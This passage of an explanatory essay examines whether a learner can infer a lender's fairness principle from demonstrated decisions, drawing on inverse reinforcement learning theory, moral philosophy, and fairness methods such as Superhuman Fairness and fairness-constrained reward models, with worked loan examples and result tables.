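Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit a given pattern of behaviour. They assume that the demonstrator is slightly random, so that it takes every possible action sometimes and better actions more often. Group rates depend on everybody who applies, so to use their result for fairness we have to treat the whole pool of applicants as the situation, s, and a complete set of acceptances and rejections as the action, a. The rewards that fit are then:

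reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the situations that follow)

Here π(a | s) is how often the lender chooses action a in situation s, λ is how random the lender's choices are, and γ is how much the lender cares about the future. The function v describes how promising the lender considers each situation. It can be any function, and each choice of v gives another reward that fits the behaviour perfectly.

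If the lender ignores the future, γ is zero and v(s) adds the same amount to every action in a pool, so it doesn't affect the lender's choices. The lender's occasional mistakes would then reveal what it wants. Suppose that, for the two hundred applicants, a repaid loan scores +0.5, a default scores −0.5, and λ is 0.1. Wrongly accepting one particular Group A applicant with a 0.3 chance of repaying loses 0.2 points on average, and also accepting a particular Group B applicant with a 0.2 chance raises the loss to 0.5. The cut-off lender would make the single mistake e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as often as the double one. A lender that also deducts 0.5 points for every person by which the two groups' acceptances differ would make the double mistake about 7 times as often as the single one, because the double mistake preserves parity. In practice, no bank decides about the same two hundred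 people thousands of times, and a bank's errors may not follow this formula.

The ambiguity is more serious if current loans affect who applies later. A lender might accept risky applicants from Group B because it wants equal acceptance rates, or because it expects them to build credit histories and become good customers. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can separate immediate rewards from future ones by watching demonstrators with the same reward in two environments, as long as the environments differ enough in how actions affect the future or how much the future counts. A branch that is about to close could provide this contrast, since a lender seeking future customers would stop making the risky loans there.

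The theorem assumes that the observer already knows how the lender would decide in every possible pool of applicants. The new Group B is one of those pools, not a second environment in this sense. An observer who has seen only the two hundred applicants can't use the theorem.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more discouraging result about changed environments. Suppose the learner knows that accepting someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying is worth 0.1 points to the lender on average. A repayment could be worth +0.5 and a default −0.5 (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1), or a repayment could be worth +1 and a default −1.25 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.1). If a recession cuts the applicant's chance of repaying to 0.5, accepting them is worth 0 on average under the first pair of values and −0.125 under the second. Other pairs could give any figure.

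This result assumes that rewards depend on what happens after the decision and can differ for every kind of applicant. If the learner can instead assume that all repayments have the same value and all defaults have the same value, it can determine both values from the average value of accepting applicants at each of two different repayment probabilities. A lender that minds defaults more in one group than in the other would violate this assumption.

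### Preferences and mistakes

Both sets of results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns its aims into decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a "planner", which includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. They prove that any reward fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely, because for every reward some conceivable planner produces the observed behaviour.

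A lender with equal acceptance rates might therefore want equal rates and be good at achieving them, or want the widest possible gap and fail as completely as possible to achieve it. Observing the lender's decisions in more populations would not help, since both explanations could fit those decisions too.

One might hope to rule out the strange explanation by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. By this standard, the simplest explanations of the bank's decisions include these:

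- The lender wants nothing and decides this way regardless.
- The lender's only aim is to make exactly these decisions.
- The lender's only aim is to avoid these decisions, and it always fails.

Each of these explanations is hardly longer than a description of the decisions themselves, which every explanation must contain in some form. Reversing both the aim and the planner of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a lender's aims from their opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of someone's aims and biases is much longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

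"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want and what counts as a mistake. FairIRL makes two of these, that the expert cares about the measures on its list and that the expert pursues them well. Most such assumptions are uncontroversial, such as the assumption that banks don't aim for the opposite of what they do.

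But reasonable assumptions about which decisions reflect a person's norms can conflict. Suppose a loan officer accepts equal shares of both groups in the morning but fewer people from Group B in the afternoon, when tired. One observer might think the officer is sincerely committed to parity but lapses when tired, and another that the officer has a prejudice but suppresses it when alert. The records fit both interpretations, so they can't be used to choose which one to train a learner on. A learner trained on the first would maintain parity all day, unlike one trained on the second.

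### Different reasons for the same decisions

Moral philosophers have a similar problem, because different theories can permit exactly the same acts. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) represents a moral theory by which properties of the available options matter and which sets of properties outweigh which. Together these determine what is permissible in each situation, but different combinations can give the same result. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism largely agree on which acts are permissible, and compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

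Dietrich and List work out which differences between theories can affect what the theories permit. In one of their examples, from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest thinks it rude to take the biggest piece of cake. The guest may take the medium piece if a large one is also available, but not if the only alternative is a small one. No fixed ranking of the pieces explains both choices, so the guest must care about how a piece compares with the others on offer.

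The demographic-parity lender rejects everyone with a 0.2 chance of repaying in the original Group B but accepts 20 such people in the new one. If a lender treats the same kind of applicant differently when the pool changes, it must be considering something besides that applicant's own prospects, though this could be a fixed number of loans to make rather than fairness.

Other differences never appear in decisions. Dietrich and List show that for any theory of the kind they study in which different properties matter in different situations, another theory permits the same acts but treats the same properties as relevant everywhere. A bank that uses demographic parity for mortgages and a simple cut-off for car loans could be following two principles, or one that depends on the type of loan. We couldn't tell which from any record of its decisions, and a learner would make the same decisions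 either way.

Dietrich and List argue that a moral theory should explain why an act is right, so the difference between two theories can matter even when they agree on every act. Some philosophers think it matters little in that case. For a learner, the reasons matter mainly when the agreement might end. For example, one lender might equalize true positive rates because it thinks qualified people deserve loans, and another only because the law requires it. Both will act the same way until the law changes, and then the second may stop equalizing the rates.

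### What a learner can do about it

If a learner's demonstrations fit several principles, it can follow one of several strategies. The table shows the effect of each strategy in the new town, where Group A is unchanged.

| Strategy | Accepted in Group A | Accepted in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the decision made about each kind of applicant | 50 | 30 |
| Commit to demographic parity | 50 | 50 |
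| Commit to equal opportunity | 50 | 60 |
| Compromise between the three principles | 50 | 45 |
| Satisfy both fairness criteria at once | 43 | 43 |

A learner that copies a decision-maker still chooses a principle implicitly, through what it copies. If it copies decisions about individuals, it accepts people with a 0.6 chance of repaying and rejects those with a 0.2 chance, just as the cut-off lender would. If it copied the acceptance rates instead, it would follow demographic parity.

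All three criteria fit the demonstrations perfectly, so a learner that commits to the best-fitting one would have to break the tie arbitrarily. Demographic parity is the safest guess because, if it is wrong, the learner accepts 20 too many people or 10 too few, whereas wrongly guessing either of the other two could mean accepting 30 too many or too few.

The compromise is never off by more than 15 people. But its acceptance rates are 50% and 45%, and its true positive rates are 75% and 66%, so it meets neither fairness criterion. The compromise may be reasonable if a small violation is only slightly bad, but not if the bank considers any violation unacceptable.

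A learner could also require both equal acceptance rates and equal true positive rates. Apart from rounding, the least costly way to do this is to accept the best 43 people in each group. The learner would then turn away seven people with a 0.9 chance of repaying and accept 13 with a 0.2 chance, which none of the three lenders would do.

Asking takes much less effort. If the bank's officers say how many people they would accept from the new Group B, their answer will show which of the three principles they follow. A learner that had already committed to one principle would have no reason to ask.

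In the meantime, the learner could accept the 30 applicants on whom the principles agree and postpone its decisions about the other 70. But all 70 belong to Group B, so postponing would itself treat the groups unequally. It would be better to ask before the branch opens.

The officers could also give their reasons. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes an artificial agent that builds up a theory of moral reasons from feedback on individual cases and uses it to rule out impermissible actions. If an officer says "accept 20 more, or Group B will have a lower acceptance rate", the learner learns more than it would from the number 20 alone.

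### Outperforming the demonstrator

*Superhuman Fairness* tries to outperform the demonstrators instead of working out what they wanted. It uses four measures: prediction error and the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Lower values are better for all of them. For each measure and each demonstration, the learner incurs a penalty:

penalty = max(0, α × (learner's value − demonstrator's value) + 1)

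The penalty disappears only if the learner improves on the demonstration by at least 1/α. In one experiment, α for demographic parity was about 36, so the required margin was 1/36, or 2.8 percentage points. If a demonstration had a gap of five percentage points and the learner a gap of three, the penalty would be 36 × (−0.02) + 1 = 0.28. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the total penalty and also adjusts α for each measure.

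The demonstrators were algorithms. For each dataset, the researchers produced 50 sets of decisions with an existing fairness method, which aimed at demographic parity on the Adult income data and at equalized odds on COMPAS. In the noisy versions, they first flipped 20% of the outcomes and group labels at random. The table shows the share of demonstrations that each method outperformed on all four measures:

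| Method | Adult | Adult with noise | COMPAS | COMPAS with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superhuman Fairness* | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Hardt and colleagues' method for demographic parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |
| A method that pursues several criteria at once | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |

The first figure must be slightly wrong or come from a separate run, because the paper also reports that the learner beat only 94% of the same kind of demonstrations on demographic parity alone. On COMPAS without noise, two standard methods also beat every demonstration, so that test was not demanding.

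The noise-free Adult result also shows that a learner can come close to satisfying two conflicting criteria by barely distinguishing high earners from everyone else. The learner's gap was 2.6 points for demographic parity and 0.7 for equalized odds, although the base rates of men and women differ by 19.9 points. Its signal (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was therefore only about 2.6/19.9 = 0.13, compared with 0.63 for the most informative equalized-odds decisions on Adult. Its error rate was 21%, compared with about 25% for rejecting everybody.

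This strategy is limited too, because the learner will ignore any criterion the demonstrators care about that is not among the measures. The paper also acknowledges that if people can state or reveal the trade-off they want, a classifier built for that trade-off should do better.

### Biased demonstrators and stated criteria

*Superhuman Fairness* assumes that the demonstrators mean well but make mistakes. Suppose a bank's officers are prejudiced, and their acceptance rates for two equally qualified groups differ by 30 percentage points. A learner with a gap of 25 points would outperform them and still be unfair. A learner that copied them would reproduce the whole gap, and one that inferred their reward could mistake the prejudice for something the bank values.

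To discount the officers' prejudice, the learner needs a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, about which part of their behaviour to treat as prejudice. Here that assumption amounts to a standard of fairness, so the learner cannot get it entirely from people whose fairness is in doubt.

The alternative is to state the criterion outright. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of responses and are then used to train a language model. Its method, FARO, fits the reward model to those choices and adds a penalty whenever the gap between demographic groups exceeds a set limit. The penalty grows during training for as long as the gap stays above that limit.

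Developers can choose between three constraints. Choi and colleagues call one of them counterfactual fairness, but it involves no causal model. It requires parity among people who share some permitted characteristic, such as age or education. On US census data about employment, the constraints left these gaps, in percentage points:

| Constraint | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Gap among people with the same permitted characteristic |
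|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| Demographic parity | 0.7 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Equalized odds | 1.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Parity given the permitted characteristic | 1.8 | 10.5 | 4.2 |

Each constraint did best on its own measure, although the equalized odds results varied too widely for the differences on that measure to be reliable. Imposing demographic parity hardly changed the equalized odds gap, so a developer who chose the wrong criterion could not count on also satisfying the right one.

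Choi and colleagues also trained reward models for three small language models and tested them on questions that invite stereotyped answers. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with demographic parity, to 10.6 with the third constraint and to 13.0 with equalized odds. The third constraint worked best for the other two models, though only narrowly for one.

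Stating a fairness criterion removes the need to guess which principle a system is meant to follow, but the criterion's effect depends on what it measures. When FARO trains a reward model on people's choices, demographic parity means the model agrees with those choices equally strongly for each group. If those people preferred stereotyped answers about both men and women, a reward model that always agreed with them would satisfy parity and still teach the language model the stereotypes.
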